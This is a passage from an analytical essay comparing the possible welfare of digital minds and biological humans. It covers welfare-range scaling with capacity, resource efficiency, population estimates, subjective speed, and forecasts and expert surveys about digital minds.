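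Elephants and people have about the same number of neurons, 0.7 billion, in the rest of the brain. Alonso and Schuck-Paim cite researchers who think basic feelings depend mainly on compact systems below the cortex. If those researchers are right, the relevant count might be about the same for both species. A defender of neuron counts could reasonably choose any of these three numbers, but would first have to decide which neurons produce feeling, a decision that a simple count was supposed to make unnecessary.

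Shriver concludes that neuron counts should be one input among many, and Fischer's team used them that way. The elephant example suggests that a digital mind could grow enormously without any growth in the part that feels. If pleasure and pain come from a small system that ranks outcomes, engineers could make a machine's memory and reasoning a thousand times larger without changing that system.

### Whether clever animals need less pain

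The biologist Richard Dawkins (2011) suggests that intelligence might reduce pain. He starts from the idea that pain warns an animal not to repeat something harmful. A clever animal can often work out what to avoid, whereas a less intelligent one might need a "massive wallop of pain" to learn the same lesson. He presents this as plausible, but his firmer conclusion is only that we have no general reason to think other animals feel pain less acutely than we do.

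Rethink Priorities similarly argues that because very intense pain is distracting, natural selection should favor pain just strong enough for the animal to learn. Animals that learn slowly probably need stronger pain. But Rethink Priorities also cautions that learning may depend more on how regularly an action leads to harm than on how much the harm hurts. Animals that die young, as many insects do, also have little time to use what they learn, and some researchers have speculated that short-lived animals are less sensitive to pain.

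A passing remark by Dawkins could even support the opposite conclusion. He asks why pain has to hurt at all, when the brain could raise something like a painless red flag. He suggests that an animal might be tempted to rebel and pursue its own enjoyment instead of its genetic interests, so it needs a harsher incentive. Clever animals can find more ways to rebel. A person, for example, can decide that a career is worth more than having children, or that a cause is worth an injury. If evolution has responded to that risk, pain might have become stronger as animals became more intelligent.

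Intelligence can also make a pain easier to bear once it has started. Someone getting a flu shot knows that the pain will soon be over and is worth having, while a dog at the vet knows neither. In experiments, people who are better at ignoring irrelevant information tend to be less sensitive to pain. But intelligence also lets people dread the next migraine, and people judge a pain more severe when they think it is unfair. The philosopher Sahar Akhtar speculates that animals with only a basic sense of time may be worst off, because they can anticipate pain but can't take comfort in knowing it will end.

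Much of this evidence concerns how much pain a mind feels in a given situation, and a mind that usually manages its pain well may still be capable of agony. In the five-factor sum, better coping would raise the average share of the range that a mind realizes without changing the range. Dawkins's suggestion concerns how strongly evolution makes a species feel pain, so it bears on the range, but only on the painful side. Clever successors that needed less pain to learn could have a narrower range than people and still have better lives.

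If pleasure and pain both weakened with capacity, the loss might be small. Suppose the range of intensity fell with capacity above the human level as slowly as the chicken estimate suggests it rises below that level. A mind of capacity 1,000 would then have a little over a quarter of the human range, and a successor civilization could make up for that with four times as many minds. Dawkins doesn't estimate how steep the fall might be, and nobody has measured it.

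### Beyond the human level

The animal estimates provide very little evidence about minds more capable than ours, because Fischer's team gave humans every trait on its list. Another species could match that score but not beat it. If a digital mind had all the same traits and a hundred abilities that no animal has, the extra abilities would not raise its score. The few values above 1, such as the octopus's 95th percentile of 1.471, come from the adjustment for speed, which the team estimated from how fast a light can flicker before an animal sees it as steady. In the five-factor sum, speed counts as subjective time instead.

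The neuron-count model is an exception because it has no upper limit. Suppose a machine had every trait on the list and a thousand times as many neuron-like parts as a human brain, and that each of the other eight models gave it a range of 1. The average of the nine models would be 112, almost all of it from the neuron count, but the median would be 1. Rethink Priorities reported medians to reduce the influence of extreme results. Using the median instead of the average makes little difference to the ranking of pigs and chickens, but it changes the answer for this machine more than a hundredfold.

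Fischer's team intended the method for only a limited range of animals. The online essay *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* quotes Laura Duffy, who wrote the team's report on how it calculated the figures, as saying that Fischer thought of adult insects as the edge cases. He included silkworms, which are larvae, to see what the model would imply, not because he thought it applied to them. If the method is doubtful for a young insect, it can't be reliable for a mind a thousand times as capable as a person's.

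Evolved and designed minds may also differ in which parts of their range they can reach. Rethink Priorities distinguishes an animal's possible range from its characteristic range, which covers the experiences common in its species. In one example, pigs and chickens can both reach 100 points above or below neutral, but pigs commonly reach 90 and chickens only 10. Natural selection works on what animals actually experience, so evolutionary arguments mostly concern the characteristic range. An engineer who could change how a mind works would care more about the possible range. The *Moral Weight Explainer* says the project estimated only what is realistic given an animal's biology, which excludes any feeling that would require a redesigned brain.

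The biological burden that limits intense distress in animals may not limit it in machines either, since a computer may be able to encode a strong signal with no more resources than a weak one, as Alonso and Schuck-Paim point out. The functional argument still applies in part, because a machine could set its priorities by making fine distinctions between mild feelings. But if extra intensity uses no extra resources, the machine's designers may never notice that it is unnecessary.

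Engineers might also copy the parts of the brain that produce feelings because those parts help animals make flexible decisions. Alonso and Schuck-Paim warn that a machine built this way could acquire an animal's capacity for pain by accident. If engineers copied those parts from a human brain, and the copy worked like the original, the machine would start with a welfare range of about 1. Later improvements to its memory and reasoning would not change that range unless they also altered the parts that produce feelings.

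## When larger minds are worth what they cost

A civilization with a fixed stock of energy and hardware could run a few large minds or many small ones. Let R be the number of human-sized digital minds the stock could run. A mind of capacity c needs c^b times the resources of a human-sized one, so the stock supports R / c^b of them, and each has a welfare range of c^a. If minds of every size realize the same average share of their range and are equally likely to feel anything, total welfare is proportional to

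**(R / c^b) × c^a = R × c^(a − b)**

If a is greater than b, larger minds produce more welfare from the same resources. If a is less than b, they produce less, and if a and b are equal, size makes no difference. Even a small gap between the exponents matters for very large minds. With a = 1.2 and b = 1, minds a thousand times as capable as people produce about four times as much welfare per unit of resources as human-sized digital minds, and minds a million times as capable produce about 16 times as much.

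Nobody has measured b, the exponent that relates a mind's resource use to its capacity, for minds of any kind. At b = 1, a mind with twice the capacity needs twice the resources. If each gain in capacity takes more hardware than the last, b is above 1. At b = 2, a mind a thousand times as capable as a person would use a million times the resources of a human-sized digital mind. Even if its welfare range had grown in proportion to its capacity, its welfare per unit of resources would be a thousandth of the human-sized mind's. Better software can raise capacity with no extra hardware, which lowers b, but it adds no welfare if feeling depends on how many parts a mind has.

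### Minds a thousand times as capable

Suppose each successor has a thousand times human capacity and uses a thousand times the resources of a human-sized digital mind, so c = 1,000 and b = 1. The table covers six values of the scaling exponent. One of them, 0.188, comes from *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* (Grilo, 2025), which found that it roughly fits Rethink Priorities' estimates for animals.

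| Scaling exponent (a) | Welfare range per mind | Welfare per unit of resources (human-sized digital minds = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.188 | 3.7 | 0.0037 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 32,000 | 32 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

At a = 0.5, the successors have only about 3% of the welfare that human-sized minds could have had on the same hardware. For minds of this size, each 0.1 added to the exponent doubles that share.

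The successors need not all be the same size, however. They could use 1% of their resources for large, very capable minds that run the civilization and 99% for human-sized minds. At a = 0.188, this mixed population would have 99% of the welfare of a population of only human-sized digital minds. At a = 2, it would have 11 times as much, nearly all of it in the large minds. Giving large minds a small share of the resources therefore loses little welfare if the exponent is low and can add a great deal if it is high.

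### Digital minds and biological humans

Supporting a biological human probably takes far more resources than supporting a digital mind of the same size. Let k be the number of human-sized digital minds living at human speed that one human's resources would support. Shulman and Bostrom expect computer hardware to become much cheaper than the upkeep of a human brain and body. They also note that virtual goods tend to cost less than housing and transport, and that a digital mind need not suffer from pollution, disease or aging. In one of their hypotheticals, the energy that sustains a person for a month would sustain ten digital minds for a year, which makes k 120.

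With the same resources, successors have k × c^(a − b) times as much welfare as biological humans. The two civilizations break even when

**a = b − log k / log c**

If k is 120 and the other numbers stay the same, the break-even exponent is 0.31. At a = 0.188, the successors would have 44% as much welfare as the humans, and at a = 0.5, almost four times as much. If the successors have only an even chance of feeling anything, the break-even exponent rises to 0.41.

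If k is 1,000, the break-even exponent is 0. Each successor then uses as many resources and can feel as much as one person, so replacing humanity with minds a thousand times as capable would leave total welfare unchanged. This match occurs only because k equals c^b. The next table starts from this case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Successors' welfare (humans = 1) |
|---|---|
| None (k = 1,000, c = 1,000, a = 0, b = 1) | 1 |
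| k = 120 | 0.12 |
| k = 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| c = 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| b = 0.8 | 4 |
| b = 1.2 | 0.25 |
| a = 0.188 | 3.7 |
| a = 1 | 1,000 |

All of these changes are plausible, and together they could change the answer much more than any one alone. For example, the population estimates for a civilization across the Milky Way have a billion digital lives for every biological one. If both populations used the same resources and lived equally long, k would be about a billion, and successors with c = 1,000 and b = 1 would do better than humans unless the scaling exponent were below −2.

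But k multiplies the result only once, whereas the effect of a gap between a and b grows as minds get larger. With k = 1,000, a = 0.5 and b = 1, successors of capacity 1,000 have 32 times as much welfare as humans with the same resources. At a capacity of one million, the two are equal. At one billion, the successors have only 3% as much. A successor civilization whose members kept expanding their minds could therefore steadily lose welfare as it became more capable.

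The efficiency factor k also gives AI successors an advantage only over humans who stay biological. If people in a human-led future ran digital minds of their own, they would benefit from k too, and the comparison would again depend on c^(a − b).

### If feeling has a ceiling

So far, each mind's range has followed the same power law however large the mind becomes. Suppose instead that the range follows the power law only until it reaches a ceiling of ten times the human range. For successors of capacity 1,000, the results at exponents of 0 and 0.188 don't change, because neither reaches the ceiling. Every exponent from 0.5 upward now gives a range of 10. Per unit of resources, the successors then have a hundredth of the welfare of human-sized digital minds and, with k = 1,000, ten times the welfare of humans. Moving from a = 0.5 to a = 2 no longer changes the successors' welfare, whereas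 without the ceiling it multiplied their welfare by about 32,000.

Once a mind has reached the ceiling, extra capacity only increases the resources it needs. With k still at 1,000, successors of capacity 10,000 would have the same welfare as humans, and successors of capacity one million would have a hundredth as much. If the ceiling is raised to 1,000 times the human range, it reduces the welfare of successors of capacity 1,000 only at exponents above 1, where they have 1,000 times the humans' welfare instead of 32,000 or a million times.

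But a ceiling on intensity might not limit the welfare of a large mind. The essay *Experience size* argues that experiences differ in size and intensity, and that any sensible theory that bases welfare on feeling has to count both. If the size of an experience grew in proportion to capacity, a mind whose intensity had reached its limit could still double its welfare range by doubling its capacity. At b = 1, the gain in welfare range would exactly match the increase in resources used. Like Shulman and Bostrom's footnote about "more conscious" minds, though, this needs a further argument that more capable minds have bigger experiences.

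### The best size for a mind

Someone who wanted the most welfare from a fixed stock of resources would choose the size of mind that produces the most welfare per unit. Shulman and Bostrom consider sizes from insect-like or even thermostat-like minds up to superintelligences with more computing throughput than everyone alive today. They argue that the best choice is a vast number of tiny minds if welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind uses, and a few giant minds if it grows faster. Human-sized minds would be best only if the curve relating welfare to resources had a threshold or a kink near the human level. Shulman and Bostrom think that would be a suspicious coincidence, although it might arise more naturally if the concept of well-being is anchored in human experience.

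The formula gives the same result as long as both exponents are constant. If a = 0.5 and b = 1, a mind with a millionth of human capacity would have a thousandth of the human range at a millionth of the cost, making it a thousand times as efficient as a human-sized digital mind. If a were 1.5 instead, it would be a thousandth as efficient. The most efficient size for producing happiness would also be the most efficient for producing misery if the minds had bad lives.

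Philosophers have found both extremes troubling. On the first, Sebo (2023) writes in *The Rebugnant Conclusion* that utilitarianism implies that if small animals or simple AI systems have more total welfare than humans, we should give them priority and perhaps create large populations of them. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine both extremes, with humanity giving way to microbes or to "ecstatic supercomputers", and note that one might find such a low priority for humans absurd enough to reject any principle that requires it. That would be a reason to doubt the total view, but it wouldn't make human-sized minds any more efficient.

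Shulman and Bostrom's argument slightly overstates what an intermediate optimum would require. Suppose every mind needs some basic equipment that uses as many resources as running a mind of capacity F. At b = 1, a mind of capacity c then uses F + c in total. If a = 0.5, welfare per unit of resources is highest when c equals F, and the curve has no kink. Very small minds are inefficient because most of their resources go to the basic equipment, and very large ones because their range grows too slowly. A ceiling on range can also produce an intermediate optimum when a is greater than b. With a = 2, b = 1 and a ceiling of ten times the human range, the most efficient mind has a little over three times human capacity.

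So an intermediate optimum isn't especially unlikely, but it would be a coincidence if it fell at the human level, since nobody has given a reason why F should be close to 1. If the overhead took a thousandth of the resources of a human-sized mind, the best size would be a thousandth of a human's, and if it took fifty times those resources, the best size would be fifty times a human's.

Even if human size were ideal, a different design might be better. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of the cortex processes detailed visual information, yet people who are totally blind seem just as aware as anyone else. An engineer who could leave out half of a human-sized mind without reducing what it feels would double k.

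The same reasoning counts against giant minds if most of their extra capacity goes into planning and memory that add nothing to their feelings. The minds best suited to running a civilization would then be quite different from the minds that get the most welfare from its resources. A successor civilization would have a lot of welfare only if it chose to build the second kind as well.

### Worms, fish and people

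Animal populations can be used to test how the exponent affects total welfare, because they range from enormous numbers of tiny brains to a few billion large ones. Grilo estimated the total welfare of humans and 14 groups of animals by multiplying each group's population by its welfare range and the quality of its average life. Quality is 1 for a fully happy life and 0 for a neutral one. Grilo calculated the welfare range by dividing an animal's number of neurons by a human's and raising the result to an exponent between 0 and 2.

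By Grilo's figures, farmed animals together have less than 2% as many neurons as humanity. Wild birds, mammals and fish together have 14.5 times as many as humanity, and soil ants, termites, springtails, mites and nematodes have 253 times as many. Nematodes, tiny worms, account for two-thirds of the soil total, even though Grilo assigns each one only 240 neurons.

The table shows each group's total welfare as a multiple of humanity's. Grilo published the totals for exponents of 0.19 and 0.5, and the other rows come from the same formula and inputs. A minus sign means the group's lives are bad on balance.

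| Exponent | Farmed animals | Wild birds, mammals and fish | Soil animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −460 | −35,000 | −17 billion |
| 0.19 | −52 | −6,240 | −418 million |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | −376 | −977,000 |
| 1 | −0.04 | −4 | −72 |
| 2 | 0.00003 | −0.0003 | −0.00002 |

Soil animals have the largest total in absolute value at every exponent up to 1.24, and humans have the largest from 1.25 upward. The switch comes above 1 because soil animals have many more neurons in total than humans. If the two groups had equal numbers of neurons and equally strong reasons to like or dislike their lives, it would come at exactly 1, just as large and small minds are equally efficient when a equals b. Farmed animals never have the largest total. Their total changes from negative to positive at high exponents because cattle, which have the largest brains in the group, outweigh the rest, and Grilo assumes that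 cattle have good lives.

Some of the inputs are guesses. Grilo rates the average soil animal's life at −0.25 but is very uncertain whether these lives are bad at all. The neuron counts for nematodes, mites and springtails come from the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A different guess about quality of life could reverse the sign of the soil total. But at an exponent of 0.5, that total is nearly a million times as large as humanity's, and it would still be almost 10,000 times as large if the average soil animal's life were a hundred times closer to neutral.

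A threshold for feeling would make much more difference. A commenter on Grilo's analysis argues that a single neuron surely has no welfare, and that the 302 neurons of an adult nematode may also be too few. Grilo replies that nobody knows whether such a threshold exists or where it would be, and gives nematodes at least a 10% chance of being sentient. They can learn by association, for example, and morphine changes how quickly they respond to heat. If nematodes feel nothing, the soil total at an exponent of 0.5 falls from 977,000 times humanity's to about 75,000 times. It would fall below humanity's only if the threshold also excluded the mites, springtails, termites and ants.

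The same question arises for tiny digital minds, which could produce the most welfare from a given amount of resources when a is less than b. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories of consciousness precise enough to apply to computers seem to imply that extremely simple systems are conscious. The commenter suggests that we would have found digital consciousness by now if a network of 302 neurons were enough, but this assumes we would recognize it, and there is no agreed test that such a small program could have passed.

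### Extending the animal curve to AI

Grilo's best guess for the exponent is 0.5. The lower figure, 0.188, is the slope of a line Grilo fitted to the estimates in *Weighing Animal Welfare*, plotting the logarithm of each animal's welfare range against the logarithm of its neuron count. The line has to pass through the human values, and it explains 78.6% of the variance in the estimates. With an exponent of 0.188, a brain needs about 209,000 times as many neurons to have ten times the welfare range.

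For a rule with only one parameter, the formula predicts the welfare range of chickens well. A hen has 221 million neurons, or 0.257% of a human's 86 billion, and 0.00257 to the power 0.188 is 0.326. This is within 2% of the median estimate in Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*, 0.332. It is nearly a fifth below the later book's mean of about 0.40, which is the fairer comparison because Grilo fitted the line to the book.

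The uncertainty around the chicken estimate is much larger than either error. A power law through its 5th percentile, 0.002, would need an exponent of 1.04, and one through its 95th, 0.869, would need an exponent of 0.02. Extended to a mind of capacity 1,000, these power laws give welfare ranges of about 1,300 and 1.2. So on the chicken evidence alone, welfare range could barely rise with capacity, rise in proportion to it, or do almost anything in between.

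Rethink Priorities is more confident in its broader claim that the vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of humans. For chickens, a tenfold difference corresponds to an exponent of 0.39. If that exponent also held above the human level and b were 1, large minds would be much less efficient than human-sized digital ones.

But it may not hold. All the estimates are for brains smaller than ours, and they come from a scoring method under which no animal can have more of the listed traits than a human. The 78.6% measures how well neuron counts reproduce those scores, and nobody has independent measurements of animal feeling to check the scores against.

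Some of the slope also reflects doubt about whether small animals feel anything. The 2023 shrimp estimate of 0.031 corresponds to an exponent of 0.25. Without the adjustment for the chance that shrimp feel nothing, the estimate rises to about 0.1 and the exponent falls to 0.17. This part of the slope can't continue above the human level, because the probability that humans feel something is already 1.

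An AI also has no neurons, so anyone extending the curve would have to count something else, such as chips, connections or operations per second. The choice affects both exponents. Suppose welfare range grows as the number of parts to the power 0.188, resource use grows in proportion to the number of parts, and capacity grows only as its square root. Then a is 0.376 and b is 2. A mind of capacity 1,000 would have a million times as many parts as a human-sized one and about 13 times the range, so its welfare per unit of resources would be roughly 75,000 times lower. If its extra capacity came entirely from better software, it would have the same number of parts as a human-sized digital mind, and therefore the same range, resource use and efficiency.

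## How many digital minds there would be, and how fast they would live

Suppose that digital minds feel exactly as strongly as people do and are equally happy, so that the two futures can differ only in numbers and time. If the human-led future stays biological, digital minds could still outnumber humans by a factor of 10⁴ to 10²³, depending on the population estimate, and numbers alone could change the comparison by that factor. If humans run digital minds on the same scale, the ratio is 1.

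### From starlight to lives

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* estimates how many biological humans or digital minds could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. It assumes that the supercluster contains 10¹³ stars and that 10¹⁰ biological humans could live around each, for a total of 10²³ at a time. For digital minds, it assumes that a planet-sized computer powered by a star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ digital minds, 10¹⁵ times the number of biological humans who could live around it.

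In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom extends the estimate to every star that space probes could reach before the expansion of the universe puts the rest out of range. His digital minds are emulations, software copies of human brains, running on computers that capture most of a star's light. The two calculations go as follows for probes that travel at 99% of the speed of light:

| Step | Biological humans | Emulations |
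|---|---|---|
| Stars within reach | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Share of stars used | 10% | All |
| Minds per star at any one time | 10⁹ | 10²⁹ |
| Years each star supports them | 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Total lives of 100 years | About 10³⁵ | About 10⁵⁸ |

*Superintelligence 8*, an online guide to that part of the book, gives the digital total as 10⁸⁵ computational operations, which Bostrom considers a lower bound.

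Two or three of the 23 orders of magnitude between the totals come from assuming that emulations use ten times as many stars for thirty times as long. The other twenty come from the number of minds per star. Bostrom assumes that humans live a billion to a planet and leave nearly all of their star's energy unused, while emulations use almost all of it. He points out that humans could live in huge rotating space habitats instead, which would raise the biological total to about 10⁴³. The ratio would then fall to 10¹⁵, which is the same as in the 2003 paper, but only by coincidence.

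The estimate also requires extremely efficient computers. A star like the Sun gives off about 10²⁶ watts, so 10²⁹ emulations would get a thousandth of a watt each, whereas a human brain uses about 20 watts. Bostrom assumes hardware that works close to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information.

Newberry assumes, more modestly, that each digital mind uses as much power as a brain and that only 1% of the available sunlight goes to digital minds. Earth could then support about 140 trillion of them, compared with 11 billion people, a ratio of about 10⁴. That ratio depends on how crowded people would let the planet become. Some estimates of how many people Earth could support run into the trillions, and with one trillion people, there would be only 140 digital minds per person.

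Newberry's figures for the Milky Way imply a billion digital minds for every biological human, but this appears to be an arithmetic slip. Newberry estimates that the Solar System could support about 2 × 10¹⁹ people and multiplies by the number of stars in the galaxy, at least 10¹¹. The product is about 10³⁰, not the 10²⁵ that Newberry gives. With the correction, the ratio is 10⁴, as it is for Earth. This changes the result for successors with a thousand times human capacity who use a thousand times the resources of a human-sized digital mind. If their welfare range were no wider than ours, they would have ten times the welfare of biological humans with the same resources, instead of a million times.

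Some uncertainties about the size of the future don't change the ratio between the two populations. At half the speed of light, probes would reach only about 3% as many stars, and alien civilizations might already occupy many of those, but both populations would shrink by the same proportion. The computing power a mind requires affects only the digital population. Bostrom allows 10¹⁸ operations per second for an emulation, while one respondent to Caviola and Saad's survey used 10¹⁵. The lower figure would make the digital population 1,000 times larger.

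### Speed uses the same budget as numbers

Electronic circuits can send signals millions of times faster than neurons can. Mogensen notes in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) that an emulated brain could conceivably fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours. Multiplying an estimate of how many digital minds there could be by how fast they could run usually counts the same hardware twice.

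To run a mind twice as fast, a computer has to perform its operations in half the time, which takes about twice as much computing power. Imagine a data center that can run a million minds at human speed:

| Subjective speed (human = 1) | Minds running | Years experienced per calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Multiplying a million minds by a speed of 1,000 would give a billion years of experience, a thousand times what the hardware can deliver. Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵⁸ lives already takes speed into account, because he divides the total number of operations by the number needed for a hundred subjective years. His total therefore doesn't depend on how much calendar time each life takes.

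Speed can add welfare if something other than computing power limits the number of minds. A fast mind needs about as much memory as a slow one, so a civilization short of memory but with processing power to spare could gain experienced time by speeding up its minds. The same would be true if a law limited how many minds could exist. But faster chips tend to use more energy for each operation, so a civilization short of energy would do better with more minds running slowly.

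### Felt time or clock time

The rows of the table are equal only if value depends on experienced time rather than clock time, as Shulman and Bostrom believe. Mogensen argues that we have no good reason to think it does. If value depends on clock time, a second of equally intense pain is equally bad for a fast mind and a slow one, however long it feels to each.

Mogensen first asks what the feeling of duration consists of. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour reported that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. Some philosophers think this happens because thoughts speed up in an emergency, which makes the outside world seem slow by comparison. Mogensen finds this plausible but sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the thoughts alongside it are faster. Faster thinking might make someone dread the pain more, but then the pain would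 be worse because it was more intense.

On another theory, experience consists of separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer if it contains more of them. Mogensen grants that extra frames might make a pain worse if people are briefly unconscious between frames and a higher frame rate fills the gaps. But the length of the gaps would limit the effect. If each frame of pain lasted 10 milliseconds and each gap 40, filling the gaps completely would make the pain five times as bad. For speed to make a pain a million times as bad, ordinary people would have to be unconscious for all but a millionth of their waking lives. Even then, the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time.

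Many people are more impressed by a thought experiment about simulations. Tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, and after her death engineers use the recording to simulate her whole life. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. Both runs perform the same computations and feel the same from the inside, so it seems they must contain the same amount of happiness and suffering.

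Mogensen replies that two pains can be indistinguishable without being equally bad. He proposes that experiences are indistinguishable if every instant of one can be paired with an instant of the other that feels just like it. An unchanging pain that lasts two seconds is surely worse than the same pain lasting one second, yet the two pass this test, because each instant of the shorter pain can be paired with the instant twice as far into the longer one.

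One commenter on Mogensen's online summary, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, objected that the pairing test is too weak, since the numbers from 0 to 1 can also be paired with the numbers from 0 to 2, even though the second range is longer. Mogensen answered that his test also requires the paired instants to feel the same. Another commenter pointed out that slowing down a processor mostly lengthens the pauses between its steps. If a mind experiences nothing during those pauses, they matter no more than dreamless sleep, and the slow Simone suffers no more than the fast one.

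The second objection is more damaging, because Mogensen himself allows, when discussing gaps between frames, that a pain might not fill all the time between its start and its end. To answer the objection, he would need experience to continue during the pauses, and nobody knows whether it would.

The clock view also has a strange consequence when computing power is fixed. With the same number of operations per second, the data center in the table could run either a million minds at human speed or a billion minds at a thousandth of that speed. If clock time counts and the minds are happy, the billion slow minds produce a thousand times as much welfare. The civilization could keep adding welfare by slowing its minds further and running more of them, until it ran out of memory to store them. This consequence doesn't refute the clock view, but it is at least as hard to accept as the idea that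 felt time matters.

If Mogensen is right, fast minds contribute much less than the usual estimates suggest. At a million times human speed, a hundred subjective years take less than an hour, so 10⁵⁸ such lives would fill only as much clock time as 10⁵² ordinary ones. The digital total would still be 10¹⁷ times Bostrom's lower biological estimate. Mogensen is uncertain, giving a 10% to 30% probability that animals differ in their experience of time in a way that matters morally, and he describes his views on this as unstable.

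### Digital minds by 2050

Populations of 10⁵⁸ would require humanity or its successors to spread through space. Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) gives the most detailed forecast for the next few decades. He uses "digital mind" for an AI system that looks like a candidate for moral concern, whether or not it feels anything. A system qualifies if it shows enough of five traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. If none of these systems were conscious, his forecast could come true without adding anything to total welfare.

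Shiller estimates the number of digital minds in two ways, one based on demand and the other on supply. For the demand estimate, he lists possible uses for digital minds, such as virtual friends, therapists, office workers and robot pets, and estimates for each when the first good product will appear, how many customers it could have and how quickly they will adopt it. For the supply estimate, he projects how much AI computing power the world will have, assumes a small share goes to digital minds, and calculates how many that share could run if each needed as much computing as Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023.

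| Year | Demand, median | Demand, 97.5th percentile | Supply, moderate | Supply, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million | 14 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 43 billion | 1.7 billion | 113 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 63 billion | 2.2 billion | 249 billion |

For 2050, the upper demand estimate is 91 billion digital minds and the optimistic supply estimate is 284 billion. Digital minds get 0.01% of AI computing power in the moderate supply scenario and 0.1% in the optimistic one, which also has faster growth in chips. These shares are guesses, and the supply estimates depend heavily on them. If all the AI computing power in the moderate scenario went to digital minds, there would be 22 trillion of them in 2045. But if each mind needed a hundred times as much computing power as the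 small language model, every supply estimate would fall a hundredfold.

Shiller expects demand to be the tighter limit, because people will probably be able to afford as many digital minds as they want for most purposes. The median demand estimate for 2045 is about a tenth of today's human population, so numbers alone would not make digital minds more important than people by then.

The average is much higher than the median because some kinds of digital minds could exist in huge numbers. Most people want only a few friends or therapists, so the number of humans limits the number of digital companions. Nothing similar limits the number of simulated people in a virtual world or AI workers in a research project. Shiller thinks huge populations of these are unlikely, but they raise the average a lot. In a simplified example, if there is a 95% chance of one billion digital minds and a 5% chance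 of 100 billion, the median is one billion, but the average is almost six billion, and 84% of it comes from the unlikely case.

A count of minds also leaves out how long each one is active. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend runs only six hours a week, about as long as its owner wants to talk. A billion such friends would have as many active hours as 54 million people awake 16 hours a day. When he adjusts for running time and for how strongly each kind of system shows the five traits, virtual friends and robot pets make up most of the median total, and AI employees and researchers make up most of the average.

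### One model or a hundred thousand conversations

Digital minds are harder to count than people, who each have one body and usually one stream of experience. Suppose a company trains one model, runs a thousand copies of it, and has each copy hold a hundred conversations at once. There is one digital mind if the individual is the model, a thousand if it is the running copy, or instance, and 100,000 if it is the conversation. Shiller counts by the role a system plays for its user, so one model that acts as a friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred minds. He chose this method partly because it is practical, and it doesn't settle how many subjects of experience there are.

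On the total view, the choice of unit should make no difference, since the experiences being added up are the same however one groups them. It does make a difference if one assumes that each unit has a human welfare range, whichever unit one picks. In this example, the total would then vary by a factor of 100,000 depending on the unit.

The choice of unit can also change the effect of the scaling exponent. If the thousand copies are a thousand minds of human capacity, their combined welfare range is a thousand times one person's, whatever the exponent. If they are a single mind with a thousand times human capacity, its range is about 32 times one person's at an exponent of 0.5 and a million times at an exponent of 2. The two ways of counting agree only at an exponent of 1.

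Bostrom's earlier work on the quantity of experience suggests counting each run of a conscious process separately. This favors counting conversations rather than models, because each conversation needs its own computation. Whether an exact duplicate of a conversation would add any value is a separate question. But a conversation may be too short or disjointed to count as a mind. One of Caviola and Saad's respondents found it plausible that today's language models already have small amounts of experience scattered across an enormous number of moments. Another imagined that all the data centers running Anthropic's AI model Claude might together have a single experience, which could be "quite an important" one.

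### What experts expected in 2025

Caviola and Saad avoided some of these problems by asking about collective welfare capacity instead of the number of minds. They told respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040 and to leave out any mind with much less welfare capacity than a human. The median respondent expected digital minds to match the welfare capacity of a thousand humans after one year, a million after two, a billion after five and a trillion after ten. A minority expected much slower growth, and the mean estimate for reaching a trillion was almost 500 years among those who thought it would ever happen.

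These figures already include intensity and speed, because the survey counted a mind that feels more strongly or runs faster as having more capacity. Multiplying the figures by either factor would also be double counting.

Respondents gave several reasons to expect the number of digital minds to grow quickly. Anyone with enough computing power to train a digital mind would probably have enough to run many of them, and software is easy to copy. One respondent calculated that a trillion minds would need 10²⁷ operations per second, assuming 10¹⁵ for each. They also cited estimates that the computing used to train AI systems grows 4.6-fold each year and that algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined 14-fold annual increase. Going from the capacity of a thousand humans to that of a trillion in nine years would require only a tenfold increase each year. But the 4.6-fold figure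 describes training, and the world's total supply of chips may not grow as fast.

Others expected a shortage of energy or money to slow growth, or thought governments might restrict digital minds. Some doubted there would be much demand for systems with feelings when systems without them could do the same work. Shiller's forecast gives this doubt some support. If the first digital mind appeared in 2040, the survey's median answer would imply a trillion humans' worth of capacity in 2050, about ten times the number of minds in Shiller's upper estimate based on demand.

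Respondents were more skeptical about minds with over a thousand times human capacity. The median share of digital welfare they expected from such minds is 7.5% in the main text of the survey report but 10% in an appendix chart. Some doubted that a thousandfold capacity made sense, and others thought developers would prefer many small systems because they would be cheaper and easier to manage. But some argued that a mind without biological limits might have no natural ceiling on its welfare, or that utilitarians might build minds with this much capacity on purpose.

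A few respondents also observed that the answer is likely to be close to either 0% or 100%. If one digital mind in a hundred had a thousand times human capacity and the rest had human capacity, that 1% would have 91% of the total capacity. This may be why the mean answer was so far above the median. Caviola and Saad add that respondents said little about the published arguments for such minds, so it is unclear whether they had rejected those arguments or never seen them.

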